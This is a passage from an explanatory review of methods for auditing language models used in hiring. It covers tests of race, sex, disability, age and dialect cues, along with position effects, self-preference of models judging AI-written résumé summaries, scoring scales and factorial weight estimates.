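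Models are less likely to recognize a paired test when each application is submitted separately, because they never see the two versions together. When asked to describe a request in their own words, the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested never called one with a single application a bias test. Separate requests are therefore the better default, while lists that disguise the test are better for systems that compare candidates directly.

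### What a name signals

A name test assumes that the model associates each name with the race the auditor intended. Even when it does, the names may signal more than race. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 11,530 people's impressions of 1,000 names. On average, they assumed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. Black names still suggested a lower class when the researchers stated the person's degree, although the gap was much smaller for graduates of elite private universities.

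These impressions may not influence decisions. *Racial Names Mostly Signal Race, Not Socioeconomic Clues* summarises a 2017 study in which Butler and Homola re-analysed an experiment on whether legislators replied to messages. They used public records to estimate what each name might signal about wealth and political resources, and found no evidence that those signals affected the replies. The two studies are compatible because one measured people's assumptions and the other measured legislators' behaviour. But education and background are much more relevant to judging a job applicant than to answering a message, so the risk that these impressions affect decisions is probably greater in hiring.

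Models also differ in what they infer from names. Morla and colleagues showed 30 names to four models and ten human volunteers, and every model and volunteer recognised the intended race every time. The volunteers took Black names as a sign of lower status in 56% of their ratings, while one model did so in 93% and Qwen never did. Two models could therefore treat Black names differently because only one associates them with poverty. The volunteers also took Hispanic names to belong to foreign-born people 95% of the time, so a gap in how a model treats those names could reflect assumptions about immigration.

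A model that marks down an applicant called Lakisha may be responding to her race or to the class it associates with her name. The reason makes little difference to her, but it affects whether the result applies to other Black applicants, many of whom have names that are also common among White people and may not face the same penalty. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of 336 first names on 26 personal and social traits, which vary widely even among names of the same race and sex. These ratings help auditors pick names that differ in perceived race but are similar in perceived class.

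Vohra and Ravikiran took their test names from this database but did not measure what their five models inferred from them. Some of the small gaps in their results could therefore mean that a model inferred little from the names.

### What the null result leaves open

The study's yes-or-no results are less reassuring than they look. The models shortlisted 56% of job applications, and the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, or about one answer out of the 600 for each group. The interval excludes anything near the 2.1 points for large US employers. But the names almost never changed a decision probably because few of the 12 résumés were borderline cases for these models. Gao and colleagues used thousands of job postings, so they had a much better chance of finding applications for which the name could change the decision.

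There are also signs of a small effect in favour of minorities. Four of the five models gave Black names slightly higher ratings in hiring. Morla and colleagues tested other models on an enlarged version of the same résumé set and found that White men scored lowest in all four model-and-prompt combinations with a significant result. In those combinations, the average scores of the highest and lowest groups differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. That difference would be enough to matter near a cut-off, but the result needs replication.

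Most of Vohra and Ravikiran's tests also used bare prompts with step-by-step reasoning turned off where possible. When they turned it on for two models, the advantage for Black names in ratings nearly vanished. More realistic prompts might reveal gaps that bare ones miss. Names are also only one signal of race, and the direction of a racial gap can depend on whether the signal is a name, a dialect or an explicit label, according to *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026).

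Vohra and Ravikiran's data show that a large racial gap in ratings or hiring rankings is unlikely for the models and conditions they tested, and that design errors can easily produce gaps bigger than the ones auditors are now looking for. The data don't establish their broader conclusion that audit results reflect the audit's design more than demographic bias. Being listed first had about twice the effect of the largest demographic difference in the rankings, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

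### A checklist for published audits

- Did the researchers choose their main comparison before collecting data, and correct for the number of comparisons they made?
- What is the smallest gap the test could reliably detect, and would a smaller one still harm applicants?
- If the audit claims that there is no bias, does it include an equivalence test with a sensible margin?
- Did the analysis recover planted disparities as small as the gap in question?
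- Did each group appear with the same applications, and equally often in each position? This should hold for every subset that the audit reports.
- Did the researchers use repeat runs or placebo groups to measure how much results vary by chance?
- Did they use several names for each group and check how the tested model reads them?
- Could the model see that the candidates were identical? If so, ties are not evidence of fairness.
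- Do the prompt, the answer format and the model's settings match the ones the employer uses?

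## Testing cues other than names and outputs other than a shortlist

A name-swap test changes one cue and usually records one decision. Real applications also reveal people's sex, ethnicity, age or disability through pronouns, clubs, languages, dates and ways of writing. Employers ask language models for salary estimates and written recommendations as well as shortlists. A system that passes a name-swap test can still respond to those other cues, or suggest different pay for men and women even if it treats them alike when picking interviewees.

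### Twelve versions of one résumé

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tested several cues and outputs together. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public dataset and made twelve versions of each, one male and one female for each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. Each version had a name with "Mr.", "Mrs." or "Ms.", pronouns, and a few phrases about memberships that hinted at ethnicity. They also added stereotyped descriptions, in which colleagues might call the man "strategic, independent, and driven" and the woman "caring, supportive, pleasant, and empathetic".

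Five models read every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter under time pressure and as a senior HR expert with fairness training. They estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. When the models used the whole profile, the senior role significantly narrowed the gap only for GPT-3.5. Telling the models to use only the name, while still giving them the full résumé, widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations.

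The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini from mid-2024, and DeepSeek-V3 from the end of 2024. The study is therefore more useful as a guide to running an audit than as evidence about current models.

Its results on ethnicity are harder to interpret, because they varied a lot between models and the cues did not always work. In a check on 504 of the versions, models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates almost every time, but they identified the White candidates as White in only 8% of answers and mostly answered that they could not tell. Comparing the other versions with the White ones therefore partly means comparing candidates whose ethnicity is obvious with candidates whose ethnicity is not.

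### Separating the name from the wording

The salary gap could come from the candidate's sex or from the adjectives. To separate the two, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and also made crossed versions, putting a man's header (name, title and pronouns) above the "female" wording and a woman's header above the "male" wording. Comparing résumés that differ only in the header gives the header's effect, and comparing those that differ only in the wording gives the wording's effect. The two effects add up to the whole gap. For DeepSeek acting as an ordinary recruiter, the header raised the man's salary by 1.47% and the wording raised it by 1.03%, for a total gap of 2.50%.

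| Model | Recruiter: header | Recruiter: wording | Senior expert: header | Senior expert: wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | 1.03% | −0.19% (not significant) | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 0.45% (not significant) | 1.51% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.68% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 0.47% (not significant) | 2.85% |

The "male" wording raised the estimate in all eight cases. The man's header clearly raised it in four, where it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. GPT-3.5 is missing because OpenAI had retired it.

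The effect of the wording may partly reflect seniority rather than sex bias. The men's descriptions could include "board committee chair" or "senior manager", and the women's "people manager" or "team lead", and an employer could reasonably expect to pay a board committee chair more than a team lead. Keita and colleagues also looked at pairs in which both candidates were a "business leader". The estimate for the man was still higher in all ten combinations, though clearly so in only six, and the adjectives still differed. The header's effect is a better measure of unequal treatment, but it is less consistent than the main result.

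But the wording matters for outcomes. Keita and colleagues cite earlier research finding that letters of recommendation described women as more caring and men as more assertive. If a model estimates a higher salary for "decisive" than for "empathetic", women whose referees describe them this way will be at a disadvantage.

### Job lists and written recommendations

The suggested jobs differed between the male and female versions, but at least for GPT-4o-mini, this was probably because the model's answers vary from run to run. An auditor could easily mistake that variation for steering. With the ordinary recruiter, the average overlap between the top five jobs for the two versions, measured as intersection over union, ranged from 0.13 to 0.37. In a small check on eight résumés, GPT-4o-mini's overlap was only 0.52 when it received exactly the same prompt twice, and 0.53 between men and women.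 The first job on the list was managerial slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, which may simply reflect phrases such as "senior manager" in their résumés.

The recommendations used more warm adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men, in every model and both roles. Much of this difference arose because the models copied adjectives from the résumés. Keita and colleagues tested for copying by deleting, from both recommendations in a pair, every adjective that appeared in only one of the two résumés. If they had deleted from each recommendation only the words in that candidate's own résumé, they would have created a false gap. "Strong", for example, was inserted only in the men's résumés, so it would have disappeared from the men's recommendations and stayed in the women's.

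For the ordinary recruiter, the deletion shrank the gap in warm adjectives from 1.0–2.3 percentage points to 0–1.3. Most of DeepSeek's gap remained, so copying does not explain all of it. In the experiment with crossed headers, the header significantly affected warm or assertive adjectives in only one of 16 tests, and in that test the man got fewer assertive adjectives.

### Cues that survive anonymisation

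Some employers remove names before screening, but the rest of a résumé can still reveal a candidate's ethnicity and sex. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this in Singapore. They generated 100 résumés for real job advertisements and added four kinds of cue: languages, school or college activities, volunteering and hobbies. For example, a Malay man might speak Malay and play sepak takraw, and an Indian woman might speak Tamil and teach dance. They used five sets of cues for each sex in four ethnic groups, which produced 4,000 versions without names. The 18 models they tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

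Every model tested could infer ethnicity and sex, with F1 scores of at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for sex. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and mistaken identifications. Once the other cues were gone, removing languages as well cut Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score from about 0.97 to 0.13. Inferring sex depended on the other cues. The score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, and 0.98 with all the cues.

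The models also compared each version with the same résumé without the extra section, to test whether the cues affected decisions. For jobs with a fairly even mix of men and women, the versions with Chinese cues won 65% of the comparisons, Caucasian ones 61%, Malay ones 59% and Indian ones 58%, with ties counting as half a win. All four exceed 50%, so almost any extra section helped.

When the models instead scored each résumé separately, Chinese men had the best average rank of the eight groups (2.25) and Malay women the worst (6.64). These ranks exaggerate the differences. A model's best and worst groups were typically six or seven percentage points apart in how often they won or got the top score.

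The cues were also less equal than Tan and colleagues intended. Four of the five sets for Chinese men included a rank or leadership position, such as basketball captain or president of the chess club, but none of the sets for Malay or Indian men did. The researchers argue that job relevance alone is unlikely to explain the results, because the order of the ethnic groups was the same in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. But leadership is useful in most occupations, so the consistent order does not rule out that explanation.

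In a follow-up test that avoids the problem, Tan and colleagues gave four models résumés that differed from the original only in the line about languages, for 98 jobs that did not ask for any particular language. The Chinese-associated version did best with all four models. Its lead over the worst version ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5-mini. This is the most convincing evidence in the study that a cue other than a name can change a decision.

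Chen and Xiao used résumés that all listed only English and put the cues in sentences about community work and interests. The nine models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. They all recognised the obvious cues, but their success with faint ones ranged from 9% to 69%, so an audit that uses only obvious cues would miss differences between models. Although the models could often identify candidates' backgrounds, the average suitability scores of minority and Anglo-Australian candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. A model that can infer someone's background may not use it when scoring candidates, so an audit has to test both the inference and its effect on scores.

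### When a cue is also a qualification

A language can reveal a person's ethnicity and also be a skill. About three quarters of Singapore's population is ethnically Chinese, so an employer there might value Mandarin even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. Tamil is a qualification for a nurse whose patients speak it, but is irrelevant to most database engineering jobs.

An auditor can change the job as well as the résumé to test whether the model treats language as a skill or as a proxy. If Mandarin helps only in jobs where staff would use it, and Tamil helps just as much in jobs where staff would use Tamil, the model is probably treating language as a skill. If Mandarin helps with every job and Tamil with none, the model is probably using language as a proxy.

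Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, separate the two paths statistically. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US population data, so that sex and race correlated with education, experience, names and home states roughly as they do in reality. A name-swap test removes those correlations on purpose. Eight models scored the résumés from 0 to 100, and the researchers divided the gap between groups into three parts:

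total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

They counted education and years of experience as qualifications, and name and home state as proxies.

Suppose there is no direct effect and women's average score is 60. It would be 63 if women had men's qualifications but kept their own names and addresses, and 62 if they had men's names and addresses but kept their own qualifications. With both changes it would be 64, the same as the men's average. Changing qualifications adds 3 points if done first and 2 if done last, so under this method qualifications account for the average of the two, 2.5 points. The proxies, names and addresses, account for the other 1.5 points of the gap. Nobody can observe these hypothetical averages, so the researchers estimate them with a statistical model.

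Yu, Park and Moon examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. In 53, qualifications and proxies both had a significant effect. In six, the gap came only through qualifications, so an employer might be able to defend it, and in another six it came only through proxies. Direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled out in six combinations, so an auditor who compared average scores would have found nothing wrong. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in eight of 20 comparisons.

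The researchers report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé did not state or show the protected attribute. This is puzzling because a model can respond to a candidate's sex only through something on the page. The effect probably came from names, since the researchers grouped rare categories to keep their estimates stable, which may have hidden part of the names' influence. An auditor should count such an effect as a proxy effect.

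Yu, Park and Moon acknowledge that the division between qualifications and proxies is also a judgment. Years of experience can penalise women who took time off to raise children, and a home state might matter for a job that must be done in person. They have not yet checked the method with a planted control. I would not rest a legal defence on this method alone, but an auditor can use it to decide which features to investigate.

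### Disability

In 2024, Glazko and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower after they added disability-related awards to it. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports a much larger test with 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates whose résumés stated their sex, race and disability status. The candidates also differed in qualifications, which the researchers controlled for statistically.

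In the 20 models with post-training, women had 13% higher odds of being chosen than similar men, Black candidates had 8% higher odds than White ones, and disabled candidates had 6% lower odds than others. Between two otherwise equal candidates, the disabled one would be chosen about 48 times in 100. Human employers in earlier experiments gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses, but they were deciding whether to reply to an applicant, not choosing between two. The direction of the disability effect varied between models, so an employer cannot assume that its own model has the average penalty.

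The study also compares the same models before and after post-training, which Gao and colleagues did not do. In ten such pairs, post-training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disability. This supports the suspicion that post-training causes much of the bias in current models.

But before post-training the models hardly responded to qualifications either, and post-training increased the weight they gave to qualifications three- to fivefold. Part of the change therefore comes from the models responding more to the résumés overall. The models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates before post-training, so this is not evidence that post-training reversed an earlier preference for White men.

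Written output needs its own check. *ABLEIST* (2025) measured harmful statements about disability in hiring scenarios that models wrote. Several models scored above 97% on some types of harm. But the baseline for candidates with no disability was 43.3%, partly because the models remarked that hiring them would save the employer the cost of adjustments. An auditor needs this baseline to judge how much a candidate's disability changed the text.

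### Age

The most substantial evidence on age comes from a study in *Nature* by Guilbeault and colleagues, summarised by Stanford University (2025). They had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names, according to Black Engineer. It portrayed the women as younger and less experienced. DIGIT reports that when ChatGPT evaluated nearly 40,000 résumés, it rated older men more highly than women for the same positions. An audit that compares old with young without separating men from women could miss this pattern.

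Newer models give a different impression when asked directly about age. In *BiasLab* (2026), nine of ten models leaned towards older workers when judging statements about which age group employers benefit more from hiring. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to choose candidates by age. Claude refused 83% of the time on age but only 8% on social class. Neither result shows how these models respond to a graduation date on a résumé.

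Answers to single questions can also change over time. Blackham (2026), in *Over 45 and looking for a job?*, told ChatGPT that a technology employer wanted "enthusiasm and new ideas". ChatGPT suggested people aged 21 to 45, but some months later it suggested people in their thirties to fifties.

A paired test of age is awkward to build because an earlier graduation date implies more experience. If the auditor adds the extra jobs, the older candidate is better qualified, but if the auditor leaves them out, the résumé has an unexplained gap. The auditor can test both versions and a third that says the résumé covers only the last ten years.

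### Dialect

The best-known study of dialect, also from 2024, is by Hofmann and colleagues. According to Keita and colleagues, it found that African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs, and that training on human preferences hid the bias at a surface level. Tan and colleagues report that Rao and colleagues (2025) found language models were biased against Indian interview transcripts compared with British ones, and linked the difference to features of the language. Applicants usually write résumés in standard English, so dialect is a bigger concern for cover letters and recorded interviews. An employer that screens these should have people write the same answers in two dialects, check that the content matches, and compare the scores.

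### Women on the shortlist, men on the higher salary

Llama-3.1-8B favoured women when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to interview and when Wang and colleagues asked it to choose between two candidates. But it gave men higher salaries in the study by Keita and colleagues, even when only the résumé header differed. GPT-4o-mini also favoured women for interviews, but its salary gap came from the wording of the résumés, so its results do not really conflict.

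The most likely explanation for Llama is that the tasks are different. Keita and colleagues told the models to "predict" a salary. Women in the United States earn less than men on average, so a model that has learned this from its training text may predict a lower salary for a woman even if it is just as likely to recommend hiring her. Post-training may also have taught the model to avoid discrimination in hiring decisions without changing what it has learned about pay. Keita and colleagues did not test either idea. The studies also used different résumés and cues, which could account for some of the disagreement.

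An auditor could test whether a model is describing the labour market or favouring some candidates by giving it the same pairs of résumés and asking three questions: whether to interview the candidate, what the candidate probably earns, and what the employer should offer. If a gap between the paired candidates appears only in the second answer, the model is describing the labour market. An employer who used that prediction to set pay could still underpay women.

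## Testing for preferences that have nothing to do with demographics

Built-in preferences, such as favouring a model's own text or the first résumé in the prompt, can affect applicants from every group. To find them, auditors adapt the paired test by varying the text's author, the order of the candidates or the details of a career, rather than the name.

### Self-preference

Many applicants now write their résumés with a chatbot, and the employer may use the same model to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this gives those applicants an advantage. They used 2,245 real résumés from 24 occupations, written before LLMs came into wide use. Nine models each read every résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of 32 to 84 words, the middle range of the originals' lengths. Each model was then shown its own summary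 and the applicant's in random order and picked the stronger one, without seeing the rest of the résumé or a job description.

The measure of bias is the difference between two selection rates:

self-preference = P(selected | the model wrote it) − P(selected | someone else wrote it)

Since the model always picks one of the two, a self-preference of 82% means it picked its own summary 91% of the time and the applicant's 9% of the time. The paper uses such figures to say how much "more likely" the model is to choose its own text, which is misleading because 91% is about ten times 9%.

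Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26% to 98%. But a model's summary could be better than the applicant's, so Xu and colleagues added two controls for quality. The first was a regression that held constant the summary's length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The five large models still showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%, while Mistral-7B's was 28% and the smallest model showed none. The version published in October 2025 gave a range of 68% to 92%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The regression also couldn't control for qualities it didn't measure, such as whether a summary picks out the right achievements.

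For the second control, eighteen people recruited online compared pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B tended to choose their own summaries even when these people preferred the applicant's. This is better evidence that quality does not fully explain the models' choices, although only three people judged each type of comparison, and each of them saw 30 pairs.

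The results between models were much weaker. The table shows whose summaries each judge favoured, and by how much, before any control for quality.

| Summaries compared | First model as judge | Second model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | DeepSeek, 28% | DeepSeek, 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek, 69% | DeepSeek, 6.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o, 45% | Llama, 1.6% |

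GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own more strongly than DeepSeek did, which suggests that models generally favour DeepSeek's writing style. After the regression, DeepSeek still favoured itself by 12% and 15.5%, choosing its own text about 56% to 58% of the time. GPT-4o still preferred DeepSeek's text, and Llama showed little preference. With the human judgments, only Llama showed a significant self-preference, of about 13% over GPT-4o. The reported margin of error for that figure is about half a percentage point, which is implausibly small for at most 90 pairs.

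Much of the large gap against human text may therefore be a preference for AI-written text in general. Having GPT-4o compare the applicant's summary with one that DeepSeek wrote would test this. If GPT-4o also picked DeepSeek's summary 91% of the time, self-preference would explain none of the gap. Xu and colleagues had the summaries for this test but did not include it. Any chatbot would help applicants if models prefer any AI-written text, but if each model prefers its own writing, applicants would have to guess which model the employer uses.

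### Recognition, uncertainty or better writing

Xu and colleagues suspect that models recognise their own writing. They cite earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own output also favoured it more, but they did not test this explanation on résumés.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support from other tasks. On a coding benchmark, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers that the judges recognised as their own, where 1 means no self-preference. The study also tested whether judges simply favour familiar text, as measured by perplexity (how unpredictable the words are to a model). Among the most familiar answers, the ratio was still 1.48 for coding, but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. Recognition may still not be the cause, since a text's style could lead a model both to recognise it and to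 favour it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most measured self-preference comes from uncertainty. A model that answered a question badly is often a poor judge of answers to it, and may pick its own bad answer almost at random. To account for this, they replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and measured how often the judge picked that one. On one set of instructions, Qwen2.5-7B picked its own bad answers 37.6% of the time and other models' bad answers 32.7% of the time, so only 4.9 points were real self-preference.

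Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, but much of it remained in some of the larger models. On exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B was still 23 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) had also found that models favoured their own wrong answers mainly on tasks they performed badly on.

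The 89.6% doesn't carry over to hiring, because most of these tasks had a right answer or at least a clear instruction to follow, and a résumé summary has neither. The control, which swaps authors, would still work for hiring, but the résumé experiment didn't include it. Until someone runs it, the evidence supports a strong preference for AI-written summaries over human ones, and only a weak and inconsistent preference for a model's own summaries over those of other models. An employer can also adapt the method of *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which subtracts independent judges' scores from the model's scores for its own text, and could use its recruiters as the judges.

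### The effect on shortlists, and two remedies

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in each of the 24 occupations. Each pool contained two résumés from each of five candidates, one with the candidate's own summary and one with a summary by the evaluating model. The model then chose four of the ten résumés. Averaged over three models, the AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields like sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and car-related work. Taken literally, these figures mean that the AI versions took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, compared with two in an even split. The advantage would be larger if the figures are percentage-point differences between the two selection rates, as they are elsewhere in the paper.

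Real candidates would also differ in their qualifications, and experience might easily outweigh a better-worded summary. The simulation is therefore a better guide to close decisions than to typical ones.

The first remedy was an instruction not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the text. The second was a vote by the original model and two small Llama models that showed little or no self-preference.

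| Model | Self-preference before | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Random votes from the two small models would have produced much of the reduction in self-preference that makes the vote look like the better remedy. They would overrule the large model a quarter of the time and cut its self-preference by exactly half, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o. They would also make the system worse at recognising good candidates, and Xu and colleagues do not report how well the panel recognised them. An employer could more simply remove the summary before the model reads the résumé, since the rest of the résumé contains the facts.

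### The order of the candidates

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs for each of 700 job descriptions in 70 professions. One CV had a man's name and the other a woman's, and a second run swapped the names. The models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. The position effect was significant in 21 of the models, and the remaining one, a version of Gemini, favoured the second candidate.

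Swapping the order and averaging separates the position effect from a preference for a candidate. Suppose a model picks Maria over Jane in 75% of runs when Maria comes first and in 45% when she comes second. Jane, when first, therefore wins 55% of the time:

preference for Maria = (75% + 45%) ÷ 2 = 60%

preference for first place = (75% + 55%) ÷ 2 = 65%

An auditor who tested only one order would have found either a strong preference for Maria or a slight one for Jane.

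An employer can use the same swap for individual decisions. If one candidate wins in both orders, that candidate goes forward. If the winner changes with the order, the employer should treat the two as tied and have a person decide. Such ties would be common. If the first-listed candidate wins 63.5% of the time in each order, the two rates add up to 127%, so they must overlap in at least 27% of pairs. In those pairs, the model picks whoever is listed first both times.

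The models Rozado tested also chose the woman in 56.9% of cases, and the preference was significant in every model. When the same models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, the difference between men and women was negligible. The CVs in each pair were closely matched, so a very slight preference could decide the choice. The result is consistent with other forced-choice tests, but we can infer little from it about an employer who scores applicants one at a time.

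Position mattered about twice as much as sex. If the two effects add, the model would pick a woman about 70% of the time when she is listed first but only 43% when she is listed second. So if an employer happened to list men first, the model would pick more men than women, even though it favours women.

Hiding the names introduced another irrelevant preference, a slight one for the label "Candidate A". When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. That result alone could be mistaken for a bias towards men, but the gap between men and women disappeared when Rozado alternated the labels between them.

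### Six ways of asking for a decision

Roy and colleagues found the opposite position effect. The four models they tested were much more likely to pick the stronger of two résumés when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. When choosing from four résumés, the models picked the strongest most often when it came last.

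The two studies used different models and prompts, and Rozado paired candidates who were about equal, while Roy and colleagues did not. Even models from the same developer can differ. Two older DeepSeek models in Rozado's set both favoured the first candidate. Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings also favoured the first position. An employer therefore can't use a published figure to correct for position and has to test its own system by swapping the order of the candidates.

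Scoring résumés separately avoids the problem, but then the choice of scale matters. For each of 14 jobs in India, Roy and colleagues wrote a résumé that met every requirement, then made versions that lacked one to three required qualifications or had one to three extra ones. Domain experts agreed with the intended order of the versions in about 80% of their judgments. Each model judged each version 20 times. The table shows the share of jobs for which the version missing three required qualifications got a lower average result than the original résumé.

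| Model | Pass or fail | Score from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

Nemotron's pass-or-fail answers were thus almost useless for detecting that an applicant lacked what the job required. The comparison slightly favors the finest scale, because it counts any drop in score, even one too small to change a decision. MiniMax gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72 with all the requirements, 59.5 without three of them and 81.2 with three extras, yet passed all three versions every time.

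Roy and colleagues also tried a checklist on which the model marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The models reliably detected added qualifications, but they detected missing ones anywhere from 26% of the time (MiniMax) to 87% (DeepSeek).

Scores from different models aren't interchangeable either. The cut-off that best reproduced a model's own pass-or-fail decisions was 53 for MiniMax and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. An employer that changes models but keeps its old cut-off could unintentionally change who gets through.

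### Recovering the weights with a factorial experiment

A paired test shows that one feature matters, but not how much compared with everything else on a résumé. A factorial experiment measures this by varying several attributes independently and testing every combination. Suppose a model gives 8.0 to a candidate with enough experience and the right skills, 7.4 with only the experience, 5.8 with only the skills and 5.2 with neither. Experience raises the average score from 5.5 to 7.7, a weight of 2.2, and skills raise it from 6.3 to 6.9, a weight of 0.6. These effects are hard to separate in real applications, where experience and skills tend to go together.

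Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used this method at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers where they work. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers and paired each with 16 project briefs, which gave 172,800 combinations. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that Malt used, rated each combination three times on a ten-point scale. A regression then estimated the weights:

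score = base + (weight₁ × attribute₁) + (weight₂ × attribute₂) + … + error

The base is the score of a well-matched European man with a master's degree and a good reputation on the site.

| Change to the profile | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience (1 year, not 5) | −2.25 |
| No history or ratings on the site | −1.19 |
| Skills far from those in the brief | −0.69 |
| Daily rate different from the client's | up to −0.52 |
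| Prefers remote work, but the project is on site | −0.50 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002, not significant |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001, not significant |

This sum explained 90% of the variation in scores, so the model behaved almost as if it were adding up points. On average, sex and ethnicity made practically no difference.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested whether each weight differed by group. A perfectly matched man with an Arabic name scored 0.026 points lower than a European man with the same profile. Inexperience lowered his score by 0.071 points less, but a lack of history on the site lowered it by 0.068 points more. An inexperienced developer with an Arabic name would therefore finish about 0.05 points ahead of his European counterpart, and a newcomer to the site about 0.09 behind. For women, the penalty for low daily rates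 was larger and the penalty for high ones was smaller.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. That conclusion is too strong for differences of less than a tenth of a point, when scores typically varied by 1.3 points. Their significance tests also treat the 16 briefs as the independent units, and tests with so few units tend to produce too many false positives.

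The near-zero averages may not hold for other tasks or occupations. When the model ranked three profiles side by side, names and education carried more weight, much as sex did in Rozado's forced choices. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the scoring for writers of search-optimised web content, women scored significantly lower on average.

The method could also show how much self-preference matters in practice. If one of the attributes were whether a person or an AI wrote the summary, the auditor could express the advantage of an AI-written summary in years of experience, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did for White names.

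### Forced choices between people's lives

A more dramatic set of experiments asks models to choose between outcomes for different kinds of people. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between hundreds of pairs of outcomes and concluded that the models have coherent values, including an unequal valuation of human lives. They used a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a utility μ and a random spread σ:

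P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (μA − μB) ÷ √(σA² + σB²) )

Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability. To get an "exchange rate" between groups, the researchers fit a curve for each group to show how utility changes with the number of people saved, then find the numbers at which the two groups' utilities are equal. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, summarises their result for GPT-4o, which valued Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones. Arctotherium used a similar method on newer models and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that was roughly egalitarian by race and sex.

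These ratios exaggerate small changes in the answers. Suppose utility rises as half the natural logarithm of the number of people saved, and the square root in the formula equals 1. The exchange rate is then 2.7 to 1 if the model picks group A over an equal number from group B 69% of the time, and 10 to 1 if it picks group A 87% of the time.

Answers also depend on the options and the setting. According to *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally across nationalities when it could choose a neutral option. Without one, as with forced choices between tied résumés, a model has to pick a side, which can look like a preference. Asking which of two outcomes a model prefers also doesn't make clear that the people in the other outcome will die.

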